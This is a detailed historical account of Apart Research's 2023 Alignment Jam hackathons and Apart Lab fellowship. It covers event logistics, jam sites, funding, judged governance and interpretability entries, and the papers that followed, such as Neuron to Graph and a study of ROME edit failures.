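# Apart Research in 2023: the Alignment Jam hackathons and the Apart Lab fellowship

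## What Apart Research was and how its weekend hackathons worked

Apart Research is a nonprofit that works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Esben Kran founded it in 2022. In 2023 it ran a series of weekend research hackathons called Alignment Jam and a remote fellowship, the Apart Lab, for teams that had done well at a hackathon. "Alignment" refers to the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. In the software industry, a hackathon is a short event where small teams build a program. Apart's teams instead did a small piece of research and submitted a written report.

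Before he became interested in AI safety, Kran had co-founded a game studio, studied cognitive science and worked as a data scientist. In 2022 he went to the San Francisco Bay Area to look for a place in the brain-computer interface industry. In Apart Research's short biography *Esben Kran*, he recalls that AI safety researchers there made him reconsider how soon AI might match human abilities in general. By then, an AI coding assistant was writing more than 15% of his code.

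Apart set out to address a shortage of alignment researchers. In a mid-2023 funding request, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, Apart Research argued that companies and public institutions would need more of them as the work became practical. Kran was then chief executive, and Fazl Barez, who was finishing a PhD, was chief technology officer. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier came to Apart as a contestant in its November 2022 hackathon. About a year later, Apart listed Hoelscher-Obermaier as co-director in another funding application.

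### The hackathons of 2022

Apart held three hackathons before 2023. The first opened on 30 September 2022 and dealt with language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers adjusted during training rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Language models learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions and write prose. Participants treated the models as black boxes, studying only their inputs and outputs, much as a psychologist gives a subject test questions. Apart's announcement, *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon*, presented the event as a trial of whether the format could produce real results and bring large numbers of newcomers into the field.

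Fifteen people submitted seven projects. One team wrote 123 prompts meant to get harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-3. The team rated 115 of the answers as dangerous, while OpenAI's filter flagged 22.

The second event, from 11 to 13 November, was much larger. It focused on interpretability, particularly mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a neural network's internal parts to work out how it computes its outputs. Neel Nanda, a researcher in that area, gave the opening talk and judged the entries with Kran. According to *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, 147 people signed up and about 70 of them submitted a total of 25 entries.

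The third hackathon, from 16 to 18 December, was about testing AI systems. This subject overlaps with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do that people can use in decisions about its safety. In the invitation, *Join the AI testing hackathon*, Apart expected the European Union's AI Act and the standards being prepared by NIST, the American standards agency, to create a need for such tests. Apart counted 63 sign-ups and 11 entries from 34 people. At both events, roughly half of those who signed up submitted anything, so the sign-up figure for one of these weekends is about twice the number of people who finished a project.

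Apart Research dates the Alignment Jams from November 2022, but it had already published *Results from the language model hackathon* by late October, when it was advertising the interpretability weekend. In its late-2023 application, Apart reported 19 hackathons since November 2022, 17 of them in 2023. That leaves two for 2022, when there were three. Apart seems to have left out the first, perhaps because it was a trial with 15 people. At least one contestant in January 2023 did count it, labelling that month's event the fourth.

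### One weekend, step by step

By March 2023 Apart had a settled routine. Its event on 24 to 26 March was about AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that steer AI development. Apart called it an ideathon because teams wrote proposals and didn't need to program.

Participants first made an account on itch.io, a website for independent video games that also hosts "game jams", contests in which people make a game in a few days. Apart used the site's game jam system to collect research reports. Participants also joined Apart's server on Discord, a chat platform, where they could ask questions and find teammates. They needed no previous experience.

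On Friday at 6 pm Central European Time, Apart introduced the weekend online, and Michael Aird, who led AI governance research at the think tank Rethink Priorities, gave the keynote. People without a team then looked for one, and at 7:30 pm work began in teams of one to five. Each team chose from a set of cases, short problem descriptions that Apart had prepared with the researcher Richard Ngo, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, the Centre for the Governance of AI and others. One case was about where AI will fit into the democratic system. Judging by the titles of the entries, others concerned the classification of AI risks and the release of a hypothetical GPT-6. For the technical hackathons, the starter material also included code templates, so teams could spend the weekend on the research question instead of getting software to run.

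On Saturday afternoon Apart held online office hours where teams could discuss their projects, and in the evening it reviewed unfinished work live in an optional session. Participants didn't have to stay for the whole hackathon. Those in the earlier hackathons spent 16 hours on average, according to *Join the AI testing hackathon*, and one of them won a prize while also attending a retreat.

Teams submitted their work as a PDF report. Alignment Jam (2023) gave them a one-page template with an opening paragraph for readers and judges, a line for the name of the chosen case, a few headings and space for acknowledgements. Teams could change the template, though Apart said a common layout made judging easier. Reports were due at 4 am on Monday in central Europe, so teams on the American west coast could work into Sunday evening.

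Participants and outside experts then judged the projects. In March the experts came from the Existential Risk Observatory and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Under the rules Apart had worked out in November, each participant had to rate five assigned projects before choosing others, which stopped people from rating only their friends' projects or those with the most eye-catching titles (Alignment Jam, 2022). They scored each project on five criteria, including novelty and whether someone else could reproduce the result, and the argument for its relevance to safety counted double. By January 2023 the participants' scores were advisory, and the judges consulted them when choosing the top four projects (Alignment Jam, 2023).

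The March governance weekend drew far fewer peer ratings per entry than the November event. Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon* lists 217 ratings for November's 25 entries, or nearly nine each, while its *AI Governance* lists 68 ratings for March's 47 entries, fewer than one and a half each. In *Increased democratic responsiveness*, Klara Helene Nielsen, who worked alone at the Aarhus site, proposed AI as a support tool for citizens' assemblies. Only one reviewer rated the entry, which placed 13th overall. That reviewer gave it a low score for topic, and the anonymous feedback explained that the proposal was more about using AI to govern than about governing AI. The feedback is useful advice for a beginner, but the rank means very little, and the judges' own choice of winners must have mattered more than the peer ratings.

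The winning teams presented their work at an online award ceremony on the Wednesday evening. The prize pool was $2,000, with another $200 for one participant drawn at random. Apart encouraged everyone to continue their projects and publish them on forums or personal blogs, and a few teams went on to write academic papers through the Apart Lab.

### Jam sites

Anyone could take part from home, but Apart also relied on jam sites, where a local group brought participants together in one room. At the interpretability hackathon in January 2023, only six of the 15 entries on Alignment Jam's list came from people working online. For the March weekend, Apart advertised 12 locations and then named 14: Ho Chi Minh City, Copenhagen, Delft, Oxford, Cambridge, Madison, Aarhus, Paris, Toronto, Detroit (with Ann Arbor), São Paulo, London, Sunnyvale and Stanford. A group in Budapest also advertised a site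 for the event, so there were probably slightly more than 14, unless some sites fell through.

Apart supplied the topic, speakers, starter material, online mentors, judges, prizes and submission system. The host found a room, advertised the event locally, fed people and kept them company. The Budapest site opened from 4 pm to 9 pm on Friday for socialising, the live talk and forming groups, then from 9 am to 9 pm on Saturday and Sunday for long blocks of work, with three meals a day.

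Hosting appealed to small groups because they did not have to produce any of the intellectual content. Renan Araujo worked at Condor Camp, an organisation that looks for talented Brazilian university students who might work on AI safety. In a comment on the request from Apart Research, Araujo wrote that Condor Camp had considered running its own hackathon, but finding good questions, speakers and mentors would have been too much work. With Apart providing all of that, Condor Camp ran a governance ideathon for about 30 people. (Araujo dates this to April 2023, but it was almost certainly part of Apart's governance weekend in late March, which had a site in São Paulo.) One former camper who had drifted away from the field led a team there, received an honorary prize and used the project to get into a research fellowship. Araujo also thought the format reduced the work for the field as a whole,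 because mentors and judges did their work once for all the sites worldwide.

Erin Robertson gave a similar account. She hosted three of the hackathons at a London hub for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources. She said the events let the hub offer technical material without much effort on mentoring. Both hosts were writing to support a funding request, so they are not a random sample.

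Mentoring had more mixed results in Budapest. Newcomers there were too shy to use the Discord channel that Apart had set up for questions. The local host found it better to visit each team about twice a day, answer what could be answered on the spot and help people write down the rest for the online mentors. Attendance was also hard to predict, which made it awkward to book a room and order lunch. About 13 people signed up for the group's first hackathon, ten came and seven stayed for most of it. The second drew about 45 applications, but only half of the applicants came.

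Hosting a site cost organisers little, largely because somebody else paid. Apart at first allowed hosts $75 per person, and later advised them to apply for funding on their own. No itemised budget for a 2023 site has come to light, but one from a 2026 site in Colombia gives an idea of the scale. Its organiser spent about $3,430 on 33 people, or $104 each, and Apart covered roughly $3,030 of it, according to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*. Food was the largest expense. The total excludes prizes, judging and the platform, which Apart again paid for centrally, and the organiser's own unpaid time. The organiser considered time the real limit on doing more, as it probably was in 2023.

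### Hazardous projects

An open contest on the weaknesses of AI systems will sometimes produce information hazards, the field's term for knowledge that is dangerous to spread. Apart left one of the December 2022 entries out of its published results for this reason, and by mid-2023 it had reported two major cases. Its procedure was to mark such a project as unsafe, remove it from the website and discuss next steps with the team. By then Apart hosted the hackathons on its own site, which made it easier to withdraw projects.

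Apart did not say what the two projects were or whether the December entry was one of them, so an outsider cannot tell how strict the standard was. It allowed some unpleasant material, since Apart had shared the results of the team that provoked GPT-3 in the first hackathon. Apart applied the standard after a team had handed in its work. In its application at the end of the year, Apart still listed hazardous publication among its likely ways to fail, and planned to refine its publication policy to include internal and external review.

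### Who paid

The largest recorded sum for the hackathons came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the AI safety field. It recommended two grants totaling $130,050 for four hackathons. Its notice is undated, but at least part of the money had probably arrived by early 2023, because Budapest had a site by that January and its host used to tell participants that Open Philanthropy was paying for the event.

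In mid-2023 Apart asked for a further $50,000 on Manifund, a website where projects publicly request charitable funding and donors explain their decisions. The money would pay a project manager for six months and fund five more hackathons, on evaluations, AI safety entrepreneurship, safety benchmarks, interpretability and AI safety standards. It budgeted $35,000 for the manager, $10,000 for prizes and $5,000 for everything else, including marketing, software, computing and travel.

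That comes to $10,000 per hackathon, compared with about $32,500 under the Open Philanthropy grants. The Manifund budget had no line for food or rooms at the jam sites, which may explain much of the gap, but Open Philanthropy published no breakdown to confirm this. Apart also had a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for general operations, and during the year it found partner institutions to sponsor individual events. Kran later reported that the Manifund money had gone towards the hackathons that these partners did not fully cover.

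## The 2023 hackathons on interpretability, governance and evaluations

Apart counted 17 hackathons in 2023, but only about half of them left enough of a public record to show what they were about and roughly when they took place. These are the eight with the clearest trace:

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Partner or guest researcher | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–22 January | Mechanistic interpretability | Neel Nanda | 15 |
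| 10–12 February | Human oversight of AI models | Gabriel Recchia, Ruiqi Zhong | Unknown |
| 24–26 March | AI governance | Existential Risk Observatory, Centre for the Governance of AI | 47 |
| 14–16 April | Interpretability | Neel Nanda | Unknown |
| From 26 May (announced) | Safety verification and benchmarks | Unknown | Unknown |
| 8–24 September (announced) | Human agency | Agency Foundations | Unknown |
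| November | Evaluations | Unknown | Unknown |
| Undated | Risks from many AI systems interacting | Cooperative AI Foundation | 21 |

The other nine are hard to identify, but they may include some of the events Apart Research was planning in mid-2023. The planned event on AI safety entrepreneurship probably went ahead, because Apart Research later named Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, as a partner.

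Apart's numbering doesn't settle the matter. If the January weekend was the fourth Alignment Jam, as one contestant labelled it, the May event should have been the eighth. But *Benchmarks for safety*, the code for one team's entry, describes the benchmarks event as the ninth. Apart may have split verification and benchmarks into two weekends, which would leave eight events missing instead of nine. By mid-2023, Apart claimed 13 hackathons since November 2022, well above what the numbering allows. That total may have included smaller gatherings, such as a Berkeley retreat that *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons* mentions in passing.

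The September event ran for more than two weeks, with sites in Austin and Prague. Its subject was agency, which *Agency Foundations Challenge* (2023) describes as both feeling in control of one's actions and actually affecting the world. The organisers feared that an AI system with a very good model of human behaviour would tend to take that control away, even while people still felt free. They invited both philosophical and technical work.

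### Interpretability

Nanda, who had helped run the November 2022 interpretability weekend, returned in January as speaker and judge. Teams competed online and at 11 sites for $2,200 in prizes. On the entry form, five teams said that someone on the team wanted to work towards publication, eight said maybe and two said no, according to Alignment Jam (2023).

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo wrote what became the best-known entry. They wanted to find out what makes GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model, produce "an" instead of "a". The correct article depends on the word that follows, but the model produces only one word at a time.

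GPT-2 passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which consists of thousands of simple units called neurons. Miller and Neo first used the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped partway through the stack, to find the MLP layer where the difference between "an" and "a" was largest.

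They then used activation patching to find which parts of the model caused the prediction. They ran the model on a sentence about climbing an apple tree and picking something, where the next word should be "an", and saved the model's internal values. Next they ran it on the same sentence with a lemon tree, where the next word should be "a", and swapped in the saved values one layer at a time. If the prediction moved towards "an", that layer mattered. They did the same with single neurons and found one that was crucial for predicting "an".

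The neuron's weights, the numbers fixed by training, supported this. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, *w*, to the model's internal state. Each word or word fragment *t* in the model's vocabulary has its own list, *e*(*t*), and the product *w* · *e*(*t*) measures how strongly the neuron pushes the model towards *t*. Miller and Neo called this kind of match "congruence", and their neuron matched "an". They then looked for other pairs of a neuron and a word that mainly matched each other, and found more neurons that predict a specific word.

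Nanda had never seen anyone seriously apply activation patching to single neurons and hadn't been sure it would work. He found that part of the weekend's work convincing and the rest weaker. For instance, the team had tried to remove the neuron's effect by reversing the sign of its activation, but neurons in GPT-2 almost never take large negative values, so this might have broken something else in the model. Nanda recommended replacing the activation with its average, and also suggested checking which words the neuron's output weights favoured. The congruence measure in the published version does much the same as that check, so the team may well have taken his advice.

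Miller and Neo published "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" on 11 February, about three weeks after the hackathon. It has 143 points from readers on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, more than any other post in the forum's *Alignment Jam* list of hackathon posts. The post only partly answers the original question. Miller and Neo found a neuron that makes the model write "an", but acknowledged that they hadn't fully explained how the model predicts that a vowel is coming.

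Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer looked for the whole circuit that the smallest version of GPT-2 uses to choose "he" or "she" at the end of a rhetorical question about a named person. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together do one job. They wrote a set of example sentences and a second set with "That person" in place of the name, so the model could not infer a gender. Then they ran Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a tool by Arthur Conmy that patches the paths between the model's parts and keeps those that matter for the task. The user has to choose a threshold high enough to avoid a large, cluttered circuit but low enough that the circuit still does the job.

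One of their circuits reached 65% of the full model's performance with 5% of its components, counting each attention unit at each word position separately. Another did better than the full model. Nanda thought the 5% figure made the result look more impressive than it was, because most words in the sentence probably have no bearing on the pronoun. He would also have replaced the name with one of the opposite gender instead of "That person", because that comparison doesn't separate detecting that a pronoun is needed for someone named earlier from retrieving that person's gender. Still, he called the project "very much the kind of work" he had wanted from the weekend.

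Michelle Lo, who worked alone and took third place, tried to automate the search for neurons with a clear meaning. For each neuron, she took the 20 texts that activated it most. She then used FastText, a program that measures how close words are in meaning, to find neurons whose top words resembled one another. Next, she swapped in similar words and kept those that made the neuron more active, a sign that it responded to an idea rather than a single word. Finally, GPT-3 described what the words had in common.

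Nanda objected mainly that the descriptions were too general. One neuron, for example, responded only to the digit in "Page: 1" in a particular document format, a much narrower role than its description suggested. The four reviewers gave Lo's *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons* an average of 4.25 out of 5 for interpretability but only 2.75 for safety. Another judge pointed Lo to Alex Foote's winning entry from November, which became the paper *Neuron to Graph*.

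Nine people wrote the remaining prize-winning entry, although the rules suggested teams of two to six. They studied soft prompts, which replace a written instruction with a list of numbers that training adjusts until the model does a task. Training several times on the same task gave a different prompt each time. The team then blended pairs of working prompts, *p* and *q*, by computing *λp* + (1 − *λ*)*q*, with *λ* between 0 and 1. The blends did about as well as the originals, and the team concluded that the working prompts form a convex set, which contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Testing a limited number of blends can suggest this but can't prove it. Nanda was impressed by how much the team had done but wasn't sure how compelling the specific results were.

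In April Nanda returned for the year's second interpretability weekend. Apart Research's *Apart Newsletter #28* and the issue before it describe the setting and several of the projects. One was OthelloScope, a tool for examining Othello-GPT, a network trained to make legal moves in the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues had found that the network represented the state of the board internally, apparently in a form that simple linear methods couldn't read. Nanda had recently shown that such methods did work if one described the board differently. OthelloScope had web pages for individual neurons, so researchers could inspect many of them by eye and form hypotheses, which would still have needed testing.

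Edoardo Pona studied whether dropout gives a neural network a privileged basis. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random neurons so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Concepts in a network with a privileged basis tend to line up with individual neurons, whereas otherwise they can lie along any combination of neurons, and there is little reason to expect a single neuron to mean anything. According to the entry's title, dropout does encourage a privileged basis. In May, Pona followed the entry with a post on dropout and superposition, the way networks store more concepts than they have neurons. The title of another hackathon post, which Kran (2023) added to the forum's list, makes the more cautious claim that dropout can create a privileged basis in one small model.

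Other April teams looked for tipping points in a model's learning and improved TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research. No ranking of the April entries seems to have survived.

### Governance

The March ideathon drew 47 entries, three times as many as the January event. Going by the titles Apart Research lists, seven were about democracy and at least four sorted AI risks into categories. Others considered whether OpenAI should delay a future GPT-6. The judges gave first and fourth place to entries on another case, which asked for policies to pause progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Second place went to an essay on a subject its author chose. It is unclear which entry came third.

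*Data Taxation*, the winning entry by Sammet, Friborg and Wale, proposed taxing the data that companies use to train large models. A formula would set the tax, which would largely spare smaller projects and raise money for other purposes. The judge who commented at length liked the idea's simplicity but raised several problems. Small groups with their own hardware might evade the tax, and some countries might become tax havens for training. The tax would also weigh heavily on a model half the size of GPT-4, even if the danger only began well above that size. The judge suggested keeping the tax low up to a larger model size and then raising it steeply.

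The same judge thought that a tax high enough to stop large companies would amount to a moratorium, while one they could afford would change little about what they did. This seems to overlook a tax in between, which could lead a company to train fewer large models or use less data in each, slowing progress without stopping it.

The team later posted the proposal on a forum as *Data taxation* and asked readers to point out problems, since it was considering wider publication. To address the enforcement problem, one commenter suggested combining the server tracking already in the proposal with a plan by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for chips that keep a record of the models trained on them. Large-scale training happens in a few data centres, so inspectors might find it easier to check than many other taxable activities.

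The second-place essay, *The AI governance gaps in developing countries*, argues that poorer countries are the most exposed to powerful AI and the least prepared for it. By its count, 26 low- and middle-income countries, about 19% of the total, had a national AI policy. Foreign companies were building much of these countries' digital infrastructure, including Huawei, which had built 70% of Africa's 4G networks. The essay warns that such companies can collect data freely where the law is weak, use it to improve their products, and lobby to keep the law weak.

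It recommends giving developing countries a part in international AI governance, making foreign companies obey local privacy law, and adapting international guidelines to local conditions. It also acknowledges that outside funding could bring the influence it warns about. Most of its evidence concerns telecommunications and data collection, and it mostly asserts, rather than argues, that the same concerns extend to advanced AI. The published text differs slightly from what the judges read because the author added sections on American companies after the weekend to balance those on China. The author spent 25 to 30 hours on the essay in total.

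*Premortem AI*, the fourth-placed entry, by Ånestrand, Endres and colleagues, demonstrated a language model that imagines how a proposed AI project might go wrong and attaches costs to the outcomes. One judge called the entry fantastic and wanted to see it developed further. But one of the event's hosts thought the demonstration showed that the idea could not work yet, since the numbers were arbitrary and the text could have applied to almost any project. The host's objection seems more serious, because a regulator could hardly base a fine on an arbitrary number.

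Among the GPT-6 entries, *GPT-6 Needs ARC Evals*, by Ellis, Kraus and colleagues, called for a law requiring developers to test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. ARC Evals, an organisation that later became METR, did such tests. The judge found the proposal clear and suggested working out how to put it into practice. Miyazawa, Mateos and colleagues, a São Paulo team, proposed legal requirements on truthfulness, privacy and harm. Their judge noted that they mostly said OpenAI should remain concerned, which would not guarantee anything.

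Podar's *Conceptualization of the National Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Authority(NAIRA)* suggested a national regulator that would reward companies for finding flaws in their competitors' models. A judge liked the incentive but pointed out that it applied only when a company released a model, so it would not address accidents during training or inside the laboratory, where the judge thought the greatest risks might lie.

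### Oversight and evaluations

The February hackathon was about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that produce more work than people can check, or work that people can't judge on their own. Recchia gave the keynote and judged the entries with Zhong.

Sophia Pung and Gabriel Mukobi worked on sandwiching, a method for testing whether a non-expert can get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do but less than an expert. Researchers then check those answers against the expert's. Such experiments are slow because they need human participants, so Pung and Mukobi replaced the non-expert with a smaller language model. It questioned a larger model about 163 multiple-choice problems from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, using two oversight techniques.

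The result was negative, but both judges liked the idea because an automated version would let researchers try new techniques much faster. Zhong suggested using a more capable model to play the human, and thought the project could become a research paper if the experiments were more thorough. A technique that works on a small model standing in for a person may not work for actual people, so researchers would eventually need human trials to check whether the model is a good substitute.

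Samuel Knoche tested cooperation with the word game Codenames. One player, the spymaster, sees which words on the board are targets and gives a hint, and a teammate guesses the targets from it. Knoche had language models play both roles, with each other and with a human partner, and scored them over 20 games. Because the two players know different things, the game tests whether a model can judge what its partner will understand. Recchia thought the work was impressively thorough for 48 hours and that such games could help researchers study debate, an oversight method in which models argue in front of a judge. Zhong noted that people find it easy to give hints for two words and suggested trying hints for more. With only 20 games, small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

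The third winning team, Ingrid Backman, Asta Rassmussen and Klara Nielsen (apparently the same Nielsen who entered the March ideathon), asked five OpenAI models to spell words backwards. This is harder than it looks because language models process text in chunks of several letters. The team tried six prompts and reported that larger models did better, that long words were harder, and that real words were easier than invented ones. Zhong thought the team's own graph showed that invented words were easier. He suggested that a model probably splits an unfamiliar word into smaller chunks, which would make its letters easier to reverse. Recchia found the sample oddly small, since the team could have generated as many words as it liked, and the link to oversight tenuous.

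Much less material survives from the benchmarks event. The notebook for *Benchmarks for safety* lists research questions, such as whether one could search a model for neurons associated with ill intent, or edit a model's memory to improve its score on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that tests whether AI agents behave unethically in pursuit of a reward. In July, a post from the hackathons examined how reliable evaluations are when one language model grades another.

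The team that won the November evaluations hackathon recorded its meetings, and the podcast Into AI Safety released them as a series. The notes to the first episode, *HACKATHON*, list what the team discussed as it began. The topics included work on using language models to write tests, and on whether a model trained to be truthful on easy questions stays truthful on harder ones. The team also discussed several software packages for running tests, and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. The notes don't name a project, so they are more useful for seeing how a team finds a question in a weekend than for learning what won.

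### Multi-agent systems

Apart ran another event with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with people and with each other. The event covered what can go wrong when several AI systems interact, including failures that tests of a single system would miss. More than 150 people signed up, and teams submitted 21 projects. Two led to workshop papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

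The partner foundation for this event was preparing a report on multi-agent risks and wanted the hackathon to contribute to it. It hired Apart to help, and the hackathon produced two contributions to the report, according to Apart Research. Apart's account doesn't identify them, so it is hard to tell how much they shaped the report.

Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, said that organising the event had gone smoothly overall despite tight deadlines. Hammond also said there were "many more participants than I was expecting" and that everyone he spoke to afterwards had enjoyed it. Apart quoted these comments in a funding application, so they were likely to be favourable. They are a good reference for Apart as an organiser, but Hammond didn't comment on the quality of the research.

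## The Apart Lab and the papers that came out of the hackathons

The earliest dated mention of the Apart Lab is in Apart Research's newsletter for the fourteenth week of 2023, in early April. Apart advertised the second interpretability weekend there and said that teams with a promising project could get "collaboration and mentorship" through the Lab afterwards. Issues from mid-December to the end of March promoted several hackathons without mentioning the Lab. It therefore probably got its name around the beginning of April, but Apart had been helping teams for longer. A paper that grew out of the November 2022 hackathon appeared in April, with Kran and Barez among its authors.

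### From weekend report to submission

At the end of 2023, Apart planned to improve how it chose fellows by looking at their research and teamwork during the hackathon weekend and then during a trial phase. Fellowships lasted three to six months, and fellows didn't have to move to London or Berkeley.

Fellows led their own projects and were first authors on their papers, a position that in machine learning usually goes to whoever did most of the work. Apart supplied mentors to advise on the research, and it managed the projects by setting deadlines and reviewing the work internally. Fellows shared their results with other researchers unless Apart's policy on hazardous information prevented it. They then submitted a paper to a conference or workshop, where outside reviewers decided whether to accept it.

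Fellows apparently worked without pay in 2023. In its budget for the following six months, Apart Research listed stipends of $1,000 per fellow as a way to grow rather than as an existing cost. It also wanted $10,000 to pay outside senior mentors about $50 an hour.

In a comment on Apart Research's mid-2023 funding request, Kran argued that people in AI safety underrated academic publishing as a way to train researchers, because it gives them a deadline and something definite to produce. A paper also tends to come with other materials, such as public code, a website, a poster and a talk for later hackathon participants. Yashvardhan Sharma, who supported the request, added that turning a weekend idea into a paper teaches people a lot and helps their careers.

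Apart later put more weight on careers. In an undated reply to a question about its impact, Apart Research argued that writing a paper, especially as first author, is often critical for the people it supports, and that they would be less likely to do so without help. It also saw peer review as a safeguard against its own poor judgement about what to research. That seems only partly right, because reviewers at a machine learning conference can tell a team that its experiment is weak but have less reason to ask whether the result matters for safety.

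### Neuron to Graph

Alex Foote's project followed the whole path from hackathon to paper. At the November 2022 hackathon, Foote worked with the texts that most activate a neuron, as Lo would two months later. These texts are long, and most of their words are irrelevant to the neuron. Foote wrote a program that cut a text down to the shortest piece that still activated the neuron strongly. The program then used BERT, an older language model that fills gaps in sentences, to replace each remaining word with likely alternatives, and measured the neuron's activation again.

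One neuron Foote studied responded to the code for a figure in a scientific article. Its activation was 2.90 on five versions of the text and at most 0.05 on four others that differed only slightly. The contrast made it much easier to see what activated the neuron.

Nanda called it "a really awesome project" and offered to discuss turning it into a more robust tool. His main criticism was that trimming or changing the words after the peak couldn't reveal anything, because a model like GPT-2 processes text from left to right. A neuron's activation on the fifth word can depend on the first five words but never on the sixth. In Foote's own example, four of the five successful versions differed from one another only after the figure code, and all had exactly the same activation.

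By April, the report had become a paper with Nanda as second author. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) fixed the problem by discarding everything after the peak. It appeared in a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and not in the main programme, though Apart described it as an ICLR publication. The paper shows some signs of haste, including a stray link to the team's draft mid-sentence. A longer version in May, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), extended the method from a sample of neurons to every neuron in a small model.

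The method starts with the 20 texts from the model's training data that activate a neuron most. It uses ten to describe the neuron and keeps the other ten for a test. The description takes four steps:

1. **Prune.** The program finds the token, meaning a word or part of a word, with the highest activation. Starting from that token alone, it adds the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reaches at least half of its value in the full text.
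2. **Measure importance.** It hides each remaining token in turn. If the activation on the peak token is *a* normally and *a*′ with another token hidden, the hidden token's importance is 1 − *a*′/*a*. A score of 0 means that hiding the token made no difference, and 1 means that it silenced the neuron. (The May paper prints the fraction upside down, apparently by mistake.)
3. **Vary.** BERT, or in May a smaller version of it, suggests replacements for the important tokens. In the May version, the program keeps a new text if the neuron's activation is still at least half of what it was.
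4. **Build the graph.** Each text becomes a path that begins at the peak token and runs backwards through its context. The program records important tokens and replaces unimportant ones with a wildcard that matches anything. Paths that begin in the same way share a branch.

One of the resulting graphs describes a neuron that fires on "except" when it follows any of several other words. Another graph has three unconnected parts, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase, which suggests that its neuron has three unrelated functions.

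A graph can also predict its neuron's activations on new text, so Foote's team could check the graph's accuracy. For each token, the program looks for a matching path and returns the activation stored at its end, or zero if there is no match. The team counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above half its maximum. It then measured precision (*P*), the share of predicted firings that happened, and recall (*R*), the share of actual firings that the graph predicted. The F1 score combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only when both are high.

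In April, Foote and colleagues tested 50 random neurons from each of the model's six layers. The average F1 score fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.42 in the last. In May, they built graphs for all roughly 18,000 neurons, which took about 48 hours on one modest graphics processor. They also compared the graphs with two simpler methods. One matched only the tokens that had activated the neuron, regardless of context, and the other also required the five preceding tokens to match.

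| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | F1, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer | F1, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Single token | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Token and five before it | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The graphs had the best F1 score in every layer, but in the last layer most of their predicted firings were wrong. Foote and colleagues explain that early neurons tend to respond to a few specific words, while later ones often respond to a general idea that people can phrase in many ways. Ten texts can't cover all those phrasings, and a graph that stores exact words can't recognise a new one.

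The test was also fairly easy. The held-out texts were among the 20 that activated the neuron most, so the scores don't show how well a graph predicts weaker activations or behaviour on ordinary text. The model's unusual design encourages each neuron to respond to only one thing, and the team expected the method to do worse on larger models and on those with a more common design.

The graphs were still useful for searching. The team looked for graphs with the same word in both the context and the peak position, and found a neuron that seemed to respond to any repeated sequence. They also found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly identical graphs. One possible reason is superposition, which can spread a concept over several neurons. Another is dropout, which Pona studied at the April hackathon, because it favors networks with spare neurons.

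In the autumn, Apart made these graphs available on a website. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) combined them with Nanda's database of the texts that activate each neuron most and OpenAI's descriptions of neurons, which GPT-4 wrote. Every neuron had its own page, much as in OthelloScope from the April hackathon, and other programs could request the same data directly. Users could also search for the neurons that respond to a given word. The paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop on explainable AI. It builds on Foote's hackathon project, but nothing in it suggests that DeepDecipher itself began at a hackathon.

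The site covered 25 models, but at publication it had Foote's graphs for only one, the six-layer model from the earlier papers, so the word search was limited to that model. A search for "hello" found seven neurons and a search for "hola" found none, which fits training data that was mostly English. Of the eight neurons for "apple", five responded to the company, two responded to the fruit, and one was ambiguous.

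Garde and colleagues also counted 20 neurons for "love" and three for "hate", and took counts like these as support for other research on emotional intelligence in language models. The counts are weak evidence for this, because a common word may simply have more neurons than a rare one. The team had done little testing yet of whether people found the site useful.

Over the next few years, many interpretability researchers turned from studying single neurons to studying features, which are patterns of activity that can involve many neurons. By late 2026 some had returned to neurons, arguing that most are easier to understand than researchers had assumed when they made this shift.

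### Side effects of editing a model

A second paper came out of the same weekend in November 2022. Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates examined ROME, a technique that changes a fact in a language model by altering the weights in one of its MLP layers. They used it to change the model's location for the Louvre from Paris to Rome. The edited model then completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The team called this a "loud fact" because mentioning the Louvre was enough to trigger it.

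ROME's creators had tested for side effects, but their test missed this one. Nanda liked how simply the team had shown the gap and wanted a public write-up. The team had also found that ROME's edits don't carry over to the facts they logically imply. After an edit that made Trump Michelle Obama's husband, for instance, the model's output did not reflect that she was Trump's wife. The paper left this out and concentrated on side effects.

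*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) starts from the existing test, CounterFact, which contains 21,919 false statements that researchers can edit into a model. After an edit, they ask the model about related facts that should stay the same. For example, after changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, they check whether the model still completes "The native language of Montesquieu is" with "French".

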